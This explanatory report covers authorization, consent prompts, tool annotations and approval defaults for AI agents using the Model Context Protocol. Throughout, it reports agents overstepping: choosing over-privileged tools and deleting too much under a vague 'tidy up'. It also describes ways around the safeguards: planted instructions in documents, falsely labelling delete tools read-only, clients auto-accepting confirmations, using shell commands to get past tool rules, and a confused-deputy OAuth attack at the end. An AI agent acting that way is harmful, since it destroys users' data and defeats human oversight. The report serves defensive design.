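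*Beyond OAuth* (2026) distinguishes an operator, such as transferring money, from its operands, such as the amount and the recipient. A scope covers only the operator, but the user's instruction contains both. Rich Authorization Requests, an extension to OAuth, can carry more detail than a scope. *Beyond OAuth* argues that this still isn't enough, because there are too many possible combinations and some values don't exist yet when the user consents. Its example is "a quarter of my Citi balance", which nobody can turn into a fixed limit before looking up the balance. Likewise, nobody knows which files in the shared drive are duplicates until the agent has read them.

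The proposed alternative is to derive a permission from the wording of the task. This would fit the user's intention more closely, but only if the software interprets the wording correctly. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) objects that a task can be ambiguous, and that someone who manipulates the prompt could obtain a broader permission than the user meant to give. A scope such as files:read is cruder, but its meaning does not depend on the prompt.

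*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes five levels of limits on an agent: which tools it can see, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, which arguments it may use, how much data comes back, and what authority it may pass to another agent. Scopes are best suited to limiting the choice of tools. When a user connects with a classic personal access token, a key she creates in her account settings, GitHub (2026) reads the token's scopes and hides the tools they don't cover. Glama's *PAT Scope Filtering* describes a different method for users who sign in through OAuth, called step-up, in which the agent can try a tool and then prompt the user for the missing scope. Hiding tools is stricter, because a model that never sees share_file is unlikely to call it and trigger a request for files:share.

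Even when a client has a narrow scope, the server it connects to may hold a more powerful credential. Of the 119 MCP servers that Zhou and colleagues tested, 81 used delegated authorisation to reach another service, such as Notion, for the user. Such a server can hold a second token with its own scopes. If the client has only files:read but the server's token allows writing, the user depends on the server's code to reject the client's write requests. The Model Context Protocol's guidance requires such servers to show the outside service's scopes on their own consent page, so a user who reads it can at least see the difference.

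### Whether there is a smallest set to request

The usual advice is to request the smallest set of scopes that will do the job. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, used the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish for their services to test whether such a set exists. Xu counted one set as smaller than another only if it allowed some of the other set's operations and no others. On Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's office and directory services, 29.8% to 33.3% of tasks had no single smallest set. For each of these tasks, at least two sets were sufficient, neither was smaller than the other, and no smaller set would do. The same was true of 3.2% of tasks built from Google's groupings of operations.

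In one of Xu's examples, an agent needs to read the details of a project in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. The bigquery scope covers 286 operations across ten services and includes permission to write. A read-only alternative exists, but it covers 565 operations across 27 services. A company that fears damage to its data should probably choose the read-only scope, while one that fears leaks might prefer the narrower bigquery scope.

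Xu generated the tasks from the tables and didn't observe real agents, so the percentages don't show how often deployed agents face this choice. They do show that "least privilege" sometimes has no single answer. Microsoft gives each permission a privilege level from 1 to 4, but these levels often can't settle the choice, because 67.4% and 74.4% of the incomparable pairs in its two main modes have the same level. In one pair with equal levels, one permission reaches 355 endpoints (the addresses at which software calls the service) and the other reaches 11.

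Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the request. An MCP refusal contains one list of scopes and has no standard place for a second, so in practice the server's developer chooses before the user sees anything. Leaving the choice to the model looks risky too. Xu offered six frontier models a mixture of scope sets, and in 22.1% of 1,708 decisions they picked one when another was at least as safe on all four of Xu's measures of risk.

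### How broad scopes are in practice

There is little direct evidence about over-broad scopes on deployed MCP servers. Zhou and colleagues didn't test for them. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) lists excessive permissions among its 38 threats, and it includes only threats that someone had carried out in a laboratory or in real use. That makes the threat credible but doesn't show how common it is.

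In a February 2026 support forum post, *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope*, gurudatta-stripe (2026) reported that the coding tool Cursor had no way to add a scope during a session, so users had to log out and consent again. The person who replied wanted to test this but had trouble finding a suitable server, because every server they used granted the same permissions as the user's account. This is one person's experience, but if it's typical, step-up consent makes little difference on many servers, because the client already has all the user's permissions.

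Excess permissions are also found outside MCP. *Improving Google A2A Protocol* (2025) cites a finding that 18.5% of OAuth deployments on the web request unnecessary scopes. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a finding that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows, which are automated jobs attached to software projects, had more privilege than they needed. These figures measure different systems, and neither can replace a survey of MCP servers.

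Excess permission may also matter more for agents than for people. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* says it persists partly because the people and programs that hold it mostly don't use it. An office worker who can delete 3,000 shared files normally leaves them alone. But the paper also cites tests of 11 agents across 544 scenarios, in which six of the agents chose an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time, even though a less privileged one would have been enough.

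### The case for wide scopes

Narrow scopes take more of the user's time. In the shared-drive example, she visits the consent page three times instead of once, as she would with one wide grant. An agent that stops halfway through a job because it lacks a scope may also leave the drive in a worse state than before, with half the invoices moved. Extra prompts don't necessarily bring extra scrutiny, since people who keep seeing similar pages tend to stop reading them. Shen and colleagues count this consent fatigue as a threat too. But users may decline a single page with a long list of scopes, according to the Model Context Protocol's guidance.

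Requesting scopes in stages seems to keep the total small. Xu simulated 23,448 workflows from Google's tables, and in 98.8% to 99.5% of them, an agent that acquired permissions one step at a time ended with a minimal set for the whole workflow. So there is little need to request everything at the start just to find an efficient combination. The result doesn't measure how often users would have to stop and approve a request, which is the main complaint about narrow scopes.

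For the shared drive, a reasonable compromise would be to request reading and moving together, since tidying needs both and a misplaced file is usually easy to put back. Deleting and sharing should each have their own scope, because a deleted file may be unrecoverable and the firm can't take back a contract once an outsider has downloaded it.

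## What the specification says about asking a person

When a user grants files:write on the consent page, the agent hasn't yet proposed any particular change to her files. Approving a specific call, such as the deletion of three named files, is a separate consent. The authorization server won't issue a token until she agrees to the scopes, but the client shows any prompt to approve a call, and no other program checks that it did.

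An agent can read something after the user's first consent that changes what it does. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) gives the example of an attacker who plants a malicious document in a company's knowledge base. If the model follows instructions in that document, the resulting call still carries a valid token with scopes the user granted. Prompting her before the call gives her a chance to notice that she never asked for it.

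### The human-in-the-loop clause

The Model Context Protocol's main provision on approving calls is in its *Tools* document, which recommends, with a SHOULD, that applications always keep "a human in the loop with the ability to deny tool invocations". Just before that, it lets developers offer tools through any interface they like, because "the protocol itself does not mandate any specific user interaction model".

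The two statements are compatible because SHOULD only recommends. The clause is also weaker than it first looks, since a user can be able to deny a call without being asked about it. A stop button arguably gives her that ability, although a deletion might finish before she could press it.

The document goes further, saying that applications SHOULD show which tools the model can use, indicate when it uses one, and present confirmation prompts "for operations". A later list narrows this to "sensitive operations", which the document doesn't define. The list also recommends showing the user a tool's inputs before sending them, so that she can catch private data before it goes to the wrong place. A developer who follows the narrower wording could let list_files run without a prompt and stop only for delete_file. This seems the better reading, given the risk of consent fatigue.

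The clause also leaves open how much one approval covers. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes the usual choice as "Allow Once" or "Always Allow", and warns that people who tire of prompts pick the lasting option, which then permits riskier calls without asking. A user who chooses "Always Allow" when the agent deletes one duplicate has also allowed it to delete the contracts. The paper proposes a program in the client that sets a boundary for each approval and prompts the user again only for calls outside it. Its developers tested the program on 984 traces from real MCP servers and ran a study with 16 users. A client could use this design, the two-button version or no prompt at all without breaking a binding rule.

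### Stricter words in the overview

The specification's overview appears to contradict this. Both the November 2025 revision and the version online in June 2026 include the sentence "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". If that sentence were binding, an agent that deleted a file without asking would violate the protocol.

But the "must" is in lower case, and the overview follows a common convention for internet standards that gives words such as MUST and SHOULD their special meaning only in capitals. The overview also states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level", and recommends, with a capitalised SHOULD, that developers build consent into their applications.

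A lower-case "must" keeps its ordinary English meaning, so a company that ignored it would have trouble claiming that it had followed the protocol's principles, but its product would still conform to the specification. The difficulty of enforcement doesn't fully explain the lower case, because MCP uses capitalised MUSTs for other parts of the client's interface that no server can see. The maintainers could have made approval of tool calls binding in the same way.

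| What the client does | Status in the rules |
|---|---|
| Lets a person deny tool calls | SHOULD |
| Asks for confirmation before sensitive operations | SHOULD |
| Shows a tool's inputs before sending them | SHOULD |
| Keeps a log of tool use | SHOULD |
| Supports questions from servers | Optional |
| Shows which server is asking, if it supports such questions | MUST |
| Gets consent before opening a web page for a server | MUST |
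| Treats tool annotations as untrusted, unless the server is trusted | MUST |

A client can therefore skip the first five rows and still conform. It could delete every file the token gives it permission to delete without showing the user anything.

Schlapbach (2026), in *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol*, writes that "user consent is mandatory" and that agents must not act without explicit approval. That matches the overview's lower-case wording but overstates what the protocol requires. Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, write that MCP doesn't specify any approval mechanism to use before a tool runs. That is correct, though MCP does recommend approval prompts. They also found that only 37.2% of 1,723 open-source applications blocked a tool call until someone approved it, which would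 be hard to explain if consent were mandatory.

### Questions from the server

A server can also request confirmation itself, through elicitation. This can be more informative than the client's own prompt, because the drive server may have data showing that a file can't be recovered once deleted or that 12 colleagues opened it this week. But the server doesn't have the user's original instruction to the agent, which was only to tidy up.

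In the July 2026 revision, Model Context Protocol's SEP-2260, *Require Server requests to be associated with Client requests*, requires every question from a server to belong to a request that the client has already made. Earlier versions only recommended this. The drive server can no longer put a question on the user's screen while her client is idle. A question may still surprise her, because the agent may have chosen to make the request without her knowledge.

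SEP-2322 proposed the change that Supabase welcomed, in which the server returns its question and the client repeats the call with the answer. The proposal justified a breaking change partly by citing the very low adoption of features such as elicitation on many remote servers.

The example in Model Context Protocol's *2026-07-28 release candidate* (2026) is the question "Delete 3 files?". On the shared drive, if delete_file accepts a list of files, it would work like this:

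1. The client calls delete_file with three file names.
2. The server deletes nothing yet. It returns the question, along with a string called `requestState`, in which it has stored what it needs to continue later.
3. The client shows the user the question and which server is asking.
4. The client repeats the call, adding her answer and an exact copy of `requestState`.
5. The server checks what it has received, and deletes the files if she agreed.

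If the client never repeats the call, the files stay where they are. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) tells servers not to assume that a client will answer or retry. Servers can ask this way only when a client calls a tool, reads a stored resource or fetches a prompt template.

Under Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026), the client reports "accept" if the user submits an answer, "decline" if she refuses, and "cancel" if she closes the window without choosing. Servers must handle refusals but may ask again on later attempts, so a badly designed server could keep asking until she gives in.

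"Accept" can mislead a careless developer. If the form has a yes/no field, the user can select "no" and press Submit. The client then reports "accept" with the value false, because she submitted the form. A server that checks only for "accept" will delete the files she wanted to keep. Forms can also have default values, which clients that support them SHOULD fill in beforehand. A developer can therefore set the default to "yes", and a user who presses Submit without reading will send that answer.

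### Whether the answer came from the user

The `requestState` string passes through the client, which could alter it. In the release candidate's sample, the string is in base64, which anyone can decode, and it contains a step number and three files named a, b and c. If a real server took its list of files from such a string, a dishonest client could replace the names after the user had approved the originals. Under the final rules, a server MUST protect the string with a cryptographic check that exposes tampering if the string affects access or what the server does. Servers SHOULD also tie it to one user and one request, and give it a short expiry time. Even so, a client could submit the same approval twice before it expires. Repeating an approval hardly matters if the file has already been deleted, but a server that redeems vouchers would have to keep its own record of which approvals it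 had used.

An easier option for a dishonest client is to answer "yes" itself. Model Context Protocol's *Multi-round-trip requests*, a guide to the official Python library, explains how a client's developer registers a function to answer the server's questions. The library passes each question to that function and then retries the call automatically. Normally the function would open a dialog box, but it could return "accept" every time, and the server couldn't tell, because it would receive the same reply as if the user had clicked the button. Such a client would break several binding rules, because clients MUST give users clear ways to decline and cancel, and MUST let them review a form before sending it.

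A server can get better evidence by putting the question on its own web page. Elicitation has a URL mode for this, in which the server supplies a web address instead of a form. The client MUST show the full address and get the user's consent before opening it, and neither the client nor the model may see what she types there. The mode exists mainly for passwords, payments and sign-ins to other services, and servers MUST NOT request passwords or payment credentials through ordinary forms. A drive provider could also use it to confirm large deletions directly with the user, though she would have to switch to her browser.

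In URL mode, "accept" means only that the user agreed to open the page, so the server has to check separately whether she finished there. The server also has to check who opened the page. In the specification's example, Alice starts connecting an outside account to a server and tricks Bob, who uses the same server, into opening her link. Bob signs in to the outside service, thinking he is connecting his own account. Without an identity check, the server stores Bob's credentials under Alice's name, and she can use his account.

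None of this helps if the client doesn't support elicitation, because the server MUST NOT send questions to such a client. The server's developer then has to decide whether delete_file should fail or go ahead unconfirmed. Failing is safer for the files, but it makes the tool useless in those clients, and the user may blame the server.

Through a feature called sampling, a server can ask the client's model, instead of a person, to write some text. The November 2025 Model Context Protocol overview stated that users must explicitly approve every sampling request, with "must" again in lower case. That passage was gone by June 2026, presumably because the project was retiring sampling. The feature will keep working in every revision published within a year of July 2026.

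### Labels on tools

A client that asks only about sensitive calls needs some way to recognise them. Tool annotations, which MCP added in March 2025, are labels that a server puts on its own tools. Four of them describe behaviour, and a Model Context Protocol post from March 2026 sets out their defaults and how a client might use them:

| Annotation | What "true" means | If the server omits it | What a client might do |
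|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing | false | Skip the confirmation prompt |
| destructiveHint | The tool may destroy something, not only add to it | true | Show a warning before the call |
| idempotentHint | Repeating the same call has no further effect | false | Retry after a failure |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside systems or people | true | Check the output for untrusted content |

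A client that follows the defaults treats an unlabelled tool as one that changes things, may destroy them, isn't safe to repeat and has contact with the outside world. This is sensible, because if a developer forgets the labels, the user gets some extra prompts rather than losing her files. It also gives developers a reason to label harmless tools, since the defaults otherwise treat list_files the same way as delete_file. But according to the same post, many servers have no labels, and clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

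Even labels set in good faith can misrepresent the risk. Sharing a contract with an outsider adds a permission and destroys nothing, so a developer could reasonably set destructiveHint to false on share_file, although the firm can't make the outsider forget what he has read. The openWorldHint label might flag this risk, but "outside" can mean outside the company network or outside the user's computer, depending on where the server runs. And delete_file may well be idempotent, since deleting a file a second time changes nothing, but the first deletion can still do harm if it was a mistake.

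Each label also describes a tool rather than a particular call, so the label on delete_file is the same whether the agent wants to remove one duplicate or 3,000 files. A label can't reflect which other tools the agent has either, although a search tool that is harmless on its own becomes risky alongside one that sends messages.

### Why an unknown server's label can't remove a prompt

Suppose a user installs a free drive organiser from a developer she has never heard of, and its server labels delete_file as read-only. If her client relies on the label, it skips the confirmation prompt and the tool deletes her files without her approval. The prompt is there partly to protect her from malicious servers, but here a malicious server can bypass it with a false label. A developer who mislabels the tool by mistake, perhaps by copying the label from another tool, would cause the same result.

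Clients therefore MUST treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A client can still add a prompt because of an untrusted label, but it should never skip one for that reason. If the unknown server labels its tool as destructive, for example, the client can safely show a warning, because a false warning adds only one click for the user.

The rule is weaker than its capital letters suggest, because the tool rules don't define a trusted server. According to the March 2026 post, most clients treat installation as the sign of trust. This merges the two consents, because the client takes the user's agreement to connect a server as grounds for believing labels that let it skip approval of later calls. She may have installed the organiser just to list her files. A client that never prompts for anything also complies with the rule, since it doesn't rely on the labels.

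### The dispute over hints

MCP's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers raised this problem when he reviewed the original proposal. He agreed that the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but wondered "how a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable". Basil Hosmer went further and argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, including the tool's display title.

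In the compromise that followed, the specification defined every annotation as a hint, instructed clients to distrust hints by default, and let each client decide how much weight to give them. This works well enough for a company that runs both the client and the server, because it knows who wrote the annotations and can discipline whoever gets them wrong. It helps someone installing a stranger's server much less, and Spahr-Summers's question still has no good answer in that case. The March 2026 post largely concedes this. It advises client developers to treat annotations from untrusted servers only as information and to rely on firmer controls for safety, such as a sandbox that limits what a program can access.

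MCP's annotations already cover most of the distinction between reading, writing and destructive actions, although Schlapbach claims that MCP has no explicit flags for actions that change something and proposes a new field for them. Schlapbach compares MCP with Schema-Guided Dialogue, a framework that Google introduced in 2019 for chat systems that book flights or restaurants. Developers using that framework flagged some services as transactional, and the system had to get the user's confirmation before using them. MCP has a similar flag but doesn't require confirmation, so a client can call delete_file without asking the user even if the tool is marked "destructive".

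### Proposals for richer labels

In March 2026, five proposals for new annotations or closely related features were open. The most developed was probably SEP-1913, which GitHub and OpenAI wrote after finding gaps while running MCP in their own products. It would add labels for trust and data sensitivity. SEP-1984 proposed a broader set for company governance and user interfaces. The other three were at an earlier stage, and each proposed a single hint (unsafeOutputHint, secretHint and trustedHint).

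Jonathan Hefner, an MCP maintainer, objected to an early draft of what became SEP-1984 because he couldn't see how the labels would change a client's behaviour. The March post turned his objection into the first of five questions for anyone who proposes a new annotation. Another is whether the proposal is a hint or a contract. The post argues that if a label is useful only when it is true, the protection belongs in the authorisation rules or in the software that runs the tool, where a server can't bypass it with a false label. By that standard, trustedHint looks doubtful, at least if a server would apply it to itself.

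The project has also formed an interest group to consider the proposals together. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* (April 2026) names one facilitator from GitHub and one from OpenAI. The group can only recommend changes, and any new label still has to go through the full proposal process. In mid-July, two weeks before the new revision, the charter listed four proposals for discussion, all still drafts. They included SEP-1913 and SEP-1984 but none of the three single hints.

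One of the four, SEP-1862, concerns "preflight checks", which would presumably let a client get information about a particular call before making it. The delete_file tool has one label for every deletion, but a preflight check could show that a particular call would remove 3,000 files, so the client could ask the user first. The client would still be relying on the server's description, and an untrusted server could give a false description of the call, just as it can of the tool.

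Agreement may be slow because the people who use MCP want different things. According to the March post, developers of autonomous agents see confirmation prompts as friction and prefer to sandbox the agent, while companies that deploy MCP internally want more labels than MCP has. A sandbox can keep an agent away from the rest of a laptop, but it doesn't help much with the shared drive, where the agent needs access to the real files to do its job.

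## What applications allow by default

MCP only recommends that clients let people deny tool calls, so each client's maker decides what happens by default. Suppose the shared drive's server labels list_files as read-only and delete_file as destructive, and the user has already granted files:write. She types "tidy up our shared drive", and the agent lists the files and tries to delete one. Whether she can approve or deny that deletion depends mostly on which client she is using.

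### One deletion in four clients

Claude Code now starts in auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code approves read-only actions and edits inside the project folder, and sends nearly everything else to the classifier. So list_files would normally run without a prompt. By default, the classifier blocks actions that irreversibly destroy files that existed before the session. Since "tidy up" doesn't name any files, the classifier would probably stop delete_file.

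The user then sees a notification instead of a question, while Claude receives the reason for the block and carries on. If she wants the deletion, she can approve it from a list of blocked actions or name the file in the chat, but general permission to delete things isn't enough. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code goes back to prompting her.

The classifier can compare the call with the user's messages, which the drive's server never receives. But Claude Code removes tool results from what it sends the classifier, so that text planted in a file can't influence the decision. As a result, the classifier can't check whether two files really are duplicates.

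In May 2026, Anthropic's *Configure permissions* still described auto mode as a research preview, and Claude Code prompted users by default the first time it used each tool. Auto mode soon became the default, but users who prefer the prompts can switch to Manual mode.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, relies more on the server's labels. As of June 2026, it required approval for any MCP tool labeled destructive, even one also labeled read-only (OpenAI, *Agent approvals & security*). So delete_file needs approval, while list_files normally doesn't. If a tool isn't destructive, Codex asks only if the tool both changes something and reaches outside systems, under a rule from February (colby-oai, 2026, *fix(core): require approval for destructive MCP tool calls*). Codex might therefore move files without asking if the server labels the drive as a closed system. In July, OpenAI added a stricter setting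 that prompts for every tool without a read-only label (Vaughan, 2026, *The Writes Mode*).

Vaughan, in *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, writes that unlabelled tools get the most restrictive treatment, which would match MCP's own defaults. But OpenAI promises approval only for tools that advertise a destructive annotation. Under either reading, the new setting lets delete_file run if the server falsely labels it read-only.

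By default, the Copilot agent in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, uses Manual permissions, which require the user to confirm any action that isn't already approved. Microsoft's *Integrate MCP servers with Copilot* warns server developers not to assume that every call prompts the user, or that readOnlyHint, which labels a tool as read-only, skips the prompt. The hint has a documented effect only in VS Code's older software for running agents, which Microsoft will remove in February 2027. As recently as March 2026, a preview copy of the post on annotations by Model Context Protocol (2026) described VS Code as running read-only tools without a prompt and asking for confirmation of all others. Developers who labelled tools to spare VS Code users some prompts may find that the labels no longer do this reliably.

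GitHub's Copilot CLI, a command-line agent, uses the same underlying software as the Copilot agent in VS Code. According to GitHub's *Allowing tools*, it prompts the user before each potentially destructive action unless the user has already given permission.

| Client and starting mode | First call to list_files | First call to delete_file | Lasting approval | Use of annotations | How to turn on automatic approval |
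|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | Normally no prompt | Classifier decides, and probably blocks it | Yes, for one tool or a whole server | In March 2026, to decide which calls can run at the same time | Already on |
| Codex, Auto preset | Normally no prompt | Prompt, if the tool has a destructive label | For the session, for some tools | Yes, to decide when to prompt | A setting sends requests to a reviewer model, or turns prompts off |
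| VS Code with Copilot, Manual permissions | Prompt, unless already approved | Prompt, unless already approved | Yes, for one tool or a whole server | Microsoft tells developers not to rely on them | A menu in the chat window |
| Copilot CLI | Probably no prompt | Prompt | Yes, for some actions | Same guidance as VS Code | The user can allow tools when starting the program |

There is less evidence about the other large companies' clients. According to the same preview copy, ChatGPT's developer mode marks each tool READ or WRITE, and marks tools without a label WRITE. That gives the user some information about the tool, but doesn't show whether a call waits for her approval. On Google's developer forum, in a post titled *How to auto-approve specific local MCP tools (bypass “Accept” prompt) in Antigravity?*, a user complained that Antigravity, Google's coding tool, asked for approval every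 time the agent wrote to a log. The user had tried to allow that one tool permanently, but Antigravity ignored the setting. This is one person's experience, possibly with an older version.

### Where the clients agree

The specification doesn't account for the differences in the table, because its recommendation on approval permits all of them. Its binding rules allow less variation. For example, the July 2026 revision requires a sign-in to fail when the response contains an unexpected issuer, and Anthropic's *MCP servers* says that Claude Code's newer MCP software, which supports that revision, does this.

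All the clients treat reading more leniently than deleting, or at least let the user do so. They make the same distinction for shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer directly. Those commands have no annotations, so the companies would most likely treat reading differently even if MCP had never existed. Claude Code runs a fixed set of commands for listing and reading files without asking. VS Code does much the same but asks before running `rm` and `del`, which delete files. Under the settings recommended in Salesforce's *Permissions and Safety*, the company's coding agent, Agentforce Vibes, runs safe reads without asking, needs approval for changes, and does not automatically approve Salesforce's own MCP write tools.

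Three of the makers have also each built a model that can approve calls instead of a person. Anthropic has its classifier, OpenAI has Auto-review, and VS Code has a level called Assisted permissions. Users' fatigue with prompts is a more likely cause than MCP, whose clause recommends a *human* who can deny calls.

Lasting approvals are cruder for MCP tools than for built-in ones, and the protocol probably does contribute to this similarity between applications. According to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, VS Code users can approve shell commands that begin in a certain way, or edits in one folder, but they can approve MCP tools only individually or by server. Zed, another code editor, can save an approval for a particular pattern of input to a built-in tool, but according to Zed's *Tool permissions*, an MCP tool can only be approved as a whole. Anthropic's Claude Code has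 the same limit in its saved rules for allowing MCP tools.

A client's developers know how their own tools work, so they can identify the folder in an editing request. A third-party MCP tool for deleting files might take a file number, a folder name and a reason for the deletion, but no MCP annotation marks which of these inputs identifies what is at risk, so a client can't reliably offer to "always allow this in the Invoices folder".

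### How the prompts disappear

In June 2025, a user complained to GitHub's then chief executive, Thomas Dohmke, about clicking "Continue" in VS Code "like it's my full-time job". Visual Studio Magazine's *Quick Tip for Faster Vibe Coding with Agentic AI in VS Code* (2025) reports that Dohmke pointed to an experimental setting that approved every tool call. Users can now turn off approval prompts from an ordinary menu.

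VS Code shows a warning the first time a user selects "Allow all". In Claude Code, a user in Manual mode can switch to auto mode by pressing Shift+Tab a few times, with no confirmation. Some prompts for shell commands also include a third answer besides yes and no, which approves the command and switches the session to auto mode. Users therefore see the option to give up prompts just when they are most likely to find them annoying. OpenAI's Codex has a command-line option that turns off prompts and another, `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox` (or `--yolo`), that also removes the sandbox.

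A user can also lose the prompts without choosing to. VS Code can run an agent in a worktree, a separate working copy of a software project, and it always sets these sessions to "Allow all". This makes sense for code, because mistakes stay in the copy until someone merges them. It makes much less sense for the shared drive, which the worktree doesn't copy, so a call to delete_file would remove the real file.

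A server can still prevent an action in such a session by asking a question first. VS Code's Autopilot approves every tool call and works without supervision until it judges the task complete. But if the drive's server responds to delete_file by asking "Delete 3 files?", VS Code cancels the question. Microsoft tells server developers not to continue with the action in that case, so the files aren't deleted if the server follows that advice. A drive company that wants protection in every client therefore has a reason to use elicitation even where the client has its own prompts.

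Anthropic has added another way for a server to require a prompt. If a server's developer marks a tool with the `requiresUserInteraction` field, Claude Code prompts the user even in auto mode or when she has a saved rule that allows the tool. The field is Anthropic's own and isn't one of MCP's annotations, so other clients will probably ignore it. It also avoids the trust problem that affects `readOnlyHint`, because a server that misuses it can only add prompts.

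### How often people approve or restrict

The most detailed figures come from OpenAI's own use of Codex. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) present a snapshot of 10,000 actions, which they call illustrative. Codex carried out 9,280 of them inside its sandbox, where it needed no approval. The other 720 would have interrupted the user under manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 of these and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of those refused and stopped to ask the user about the other three.

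That would reduce interruptions by a factor of about 200, but the figure counts a model's decisions. Trębacz and colleagues measured the approval rate of around 99% on requests that users had already approved. It therefore shows that the reviewer rarely refuses something a person would accept, but not how often people click "yes". A reviewer that approved everything would have an even higher rate.

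In tests on artificial cases, designed to find what it misses, Auto-review refused 99.3% of actions caused by planted instructions, such as uploading secrets, but only 90.3% of actions in which the agent was overeager. The second figure matters more for the shared drive, where the most likely problem is an agent that takes "tidy up" too far. A reviewer that approves about one in ten such actions would be useful, but a firm shouldn't rely on it to protect its only copy of a contract.

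By April 2026, most of the tokens that OpenAI's staff used in the Codex desktop application came from sessions in Auto-review mode. Tokens are the units of text that a model processes, so counting them gives extra weight to long sessions. OpenAI's staff may also trust the feature more than its customers do.

Model Context Protocol reports that about 17% of users enable GitHub's read-only mode, which removes every tool that isn't labelled read-only. This is a stronger choice than asking for prompts, because the agent can no longer write anything. Some of the other 83% presumably need an agent that can edit code or open issues, so the figure doesn't show that they're unconcerned about risk. It suggests that a protection users have to switch on will reach only a minority of them, and that the default mode matters more.

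### Prompts against sandboxes

Trębacz and colleagues argue that frequent prompts make users less safe. People who tire of them switch to full access, where the sandbox no longer blocks anything. Others approve commands they don't understand, or write very broad exceptions. OpenAI found that a "sizable minority" of its internal users had allowed every command beginning with "python". A Python script can do almost anything on a computer, so this exception lets through most of what the prompts were supposed to catch.

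A sandbox works whether or not anyone is paying attention. If it prevents a program from writing outside one folder, that limit applies to the five-hundredth command as it did to the first. In OpenAI's snapshot, the sandbox also removed the need for approval prompts on 93% of actions. For an agent that edits and tests code on a laptop, these are convincing reasons to rely on the sandbox first and keep prompts for the exceptions.

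The case is much weaker for MCP tools. VS Code's sandbox covers only terminal commands, and Anthropic says Claude Code's covers only shell commands and the programs they start. Neither sandbox affects a call to delete_file, which runs on the drive company's computers. The user can instead narrow the access token, remove the tool, or have someone or something review the call.

A person who reviews a call can use knowledge that neither the server nor a reviewing model has. She may know, for example, that a colleague still needs the file called "old_final_2". She can also correct the agent. When she refuses a call in Claude Code, she can attach a comment explaining why, and Claude can act on it. A reply such as "no, leave anything from the legal team" therefore prevents more than one deletion. Auto mode removes most of these opportunities. It also encourages Claude to keep working without asking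 clarifying questions, even though an instruction like "tidy up" needs clarifying.

The user can set some limits in advance. If she writes "don't delete anything", the classifier treats that as a reason to block deletions. But Claude Code doesn't save the instruction as a rule, and when it condenses the earlier part of a long conversation, the instruction can disappear. Anthropic recommends a deny rule if she wants a guarantee.

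Approval prompts are most useful for the few MCP calls that nobody can undo. A good default for the shared drive would let the agent list and read files freely, but show the user the file names before the agent deletes or shares anything. All four clients in the table can be set up roughly this way, but none is certain to use these settings by default with every server.

### Agents that act without the protocol

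Many agents don't need MCP, which is the main objection to calling it a standard for delegation. Claude Code comes with tools for editing files, fetching web pages and running shell commands, and Anthropic's list of these tools presents MCP servers as a way to add more. If shell commands are allowed, Claude can use them to contact any web address, unless something else blocks the connection. GitHub warns in its guidance for Copilot CLI that a shell command can do anything the user's account can do, including deleting files and pushing code.

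Suppose the firm's shared drive also appears as an ordinary folder on the user's laptop, as many drive services allow. Her agent can delete a contract there with `rm`, and the drive software will then delete it for everyone. Because the server receives no call to delete_file, it can't ask her to confirm, and the tool's destructive label and any rule against using the tool have no effect. The client's rules for shell commands may still stop the command, but Anthropic warns that a rule against a command may miss the same program when the agent runs it in a different form.

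An agent could also write a short program that calls the drive company's programming interface directly. The user would keep some protection, because the company enforces scopes on its access tokens whether or not the request comes through MCP. She would lose what MCP adds, such as tool labels and questions from the server.

The objection is strongest for coding agents, which nearly always have a command line. It is weaker for a chat assistant that has no shell and can reach the drive only through a connector its maker provides, because MCP's rules then apply to everything the assistant does on the drive. Model Context Protocol accepts part of the objection, noting that a single planted instruction can cause an agent with unrestricted shell access to leak data, whether the shell came through MCP or was built into the client. It adds that MCP makes such leaks easier to set up, because people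 combine tools from several servers in one session.

There doesn't seem to be a published count of how much agent activity goes through MCP and how much through shell commands or built-in tools. The monthly count of Claude's connector calls has no matching figure for the other routes. OpenAI's 10,000 actions aren't divided by route either, although Trębacz and colleagues describe the ones that needed approval as often "mundane network calls or simple python scripts", which sounds more like shell use than MCP.

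Even in a careful count, it would be hard to decide which actions are MCP activity. In Cowork, a feature of Claude's desktop application, Claude runs shell commands through a tool named `mcp__workspace__bash`. A count based on tool names would include all of these commands as MCP activity, even a file deletion with `rm`.

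## How authority ends up with the wrong party

Scopes and approval prompts limit what an agent may do for its user. They protect the user much less if someone else can use the user's permissions through a server or the user's own agent. That person doesn't need to steal a password or forge a token. A server may use one person's rights on behalf of another, or fail to tell its callers apart. A tool's description may mislead the model, or several tools that are harmless on their own may be dangerous in combination.

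### A server that acts for the wrong person

Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone who lacks its authority gets it to use that authority for them. An MCP server that sits between a user's client and another company's service can become one. Suppose a cloud drive provider has no MCP server, so the user connects through one run by a small software company. That company registered once with the drive provider, and its server uses the same client ID for every customer and assistant.

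The user signs in and agrees, and the drive provider leaves a cookie in her browser so it doesn't have to ask again. Later, an attacker registers his own client with the small company's server and persuades her to open a sign-in link for it. The drive provider recognizes the client ID and the cookie, so it skips the consent page. The small company's server then sends an authorization code to the attacker's return address, and he exchanges the code for a token that gives him access to her files. She never agreed to his client, and the drive provider couldn't have known it existed.

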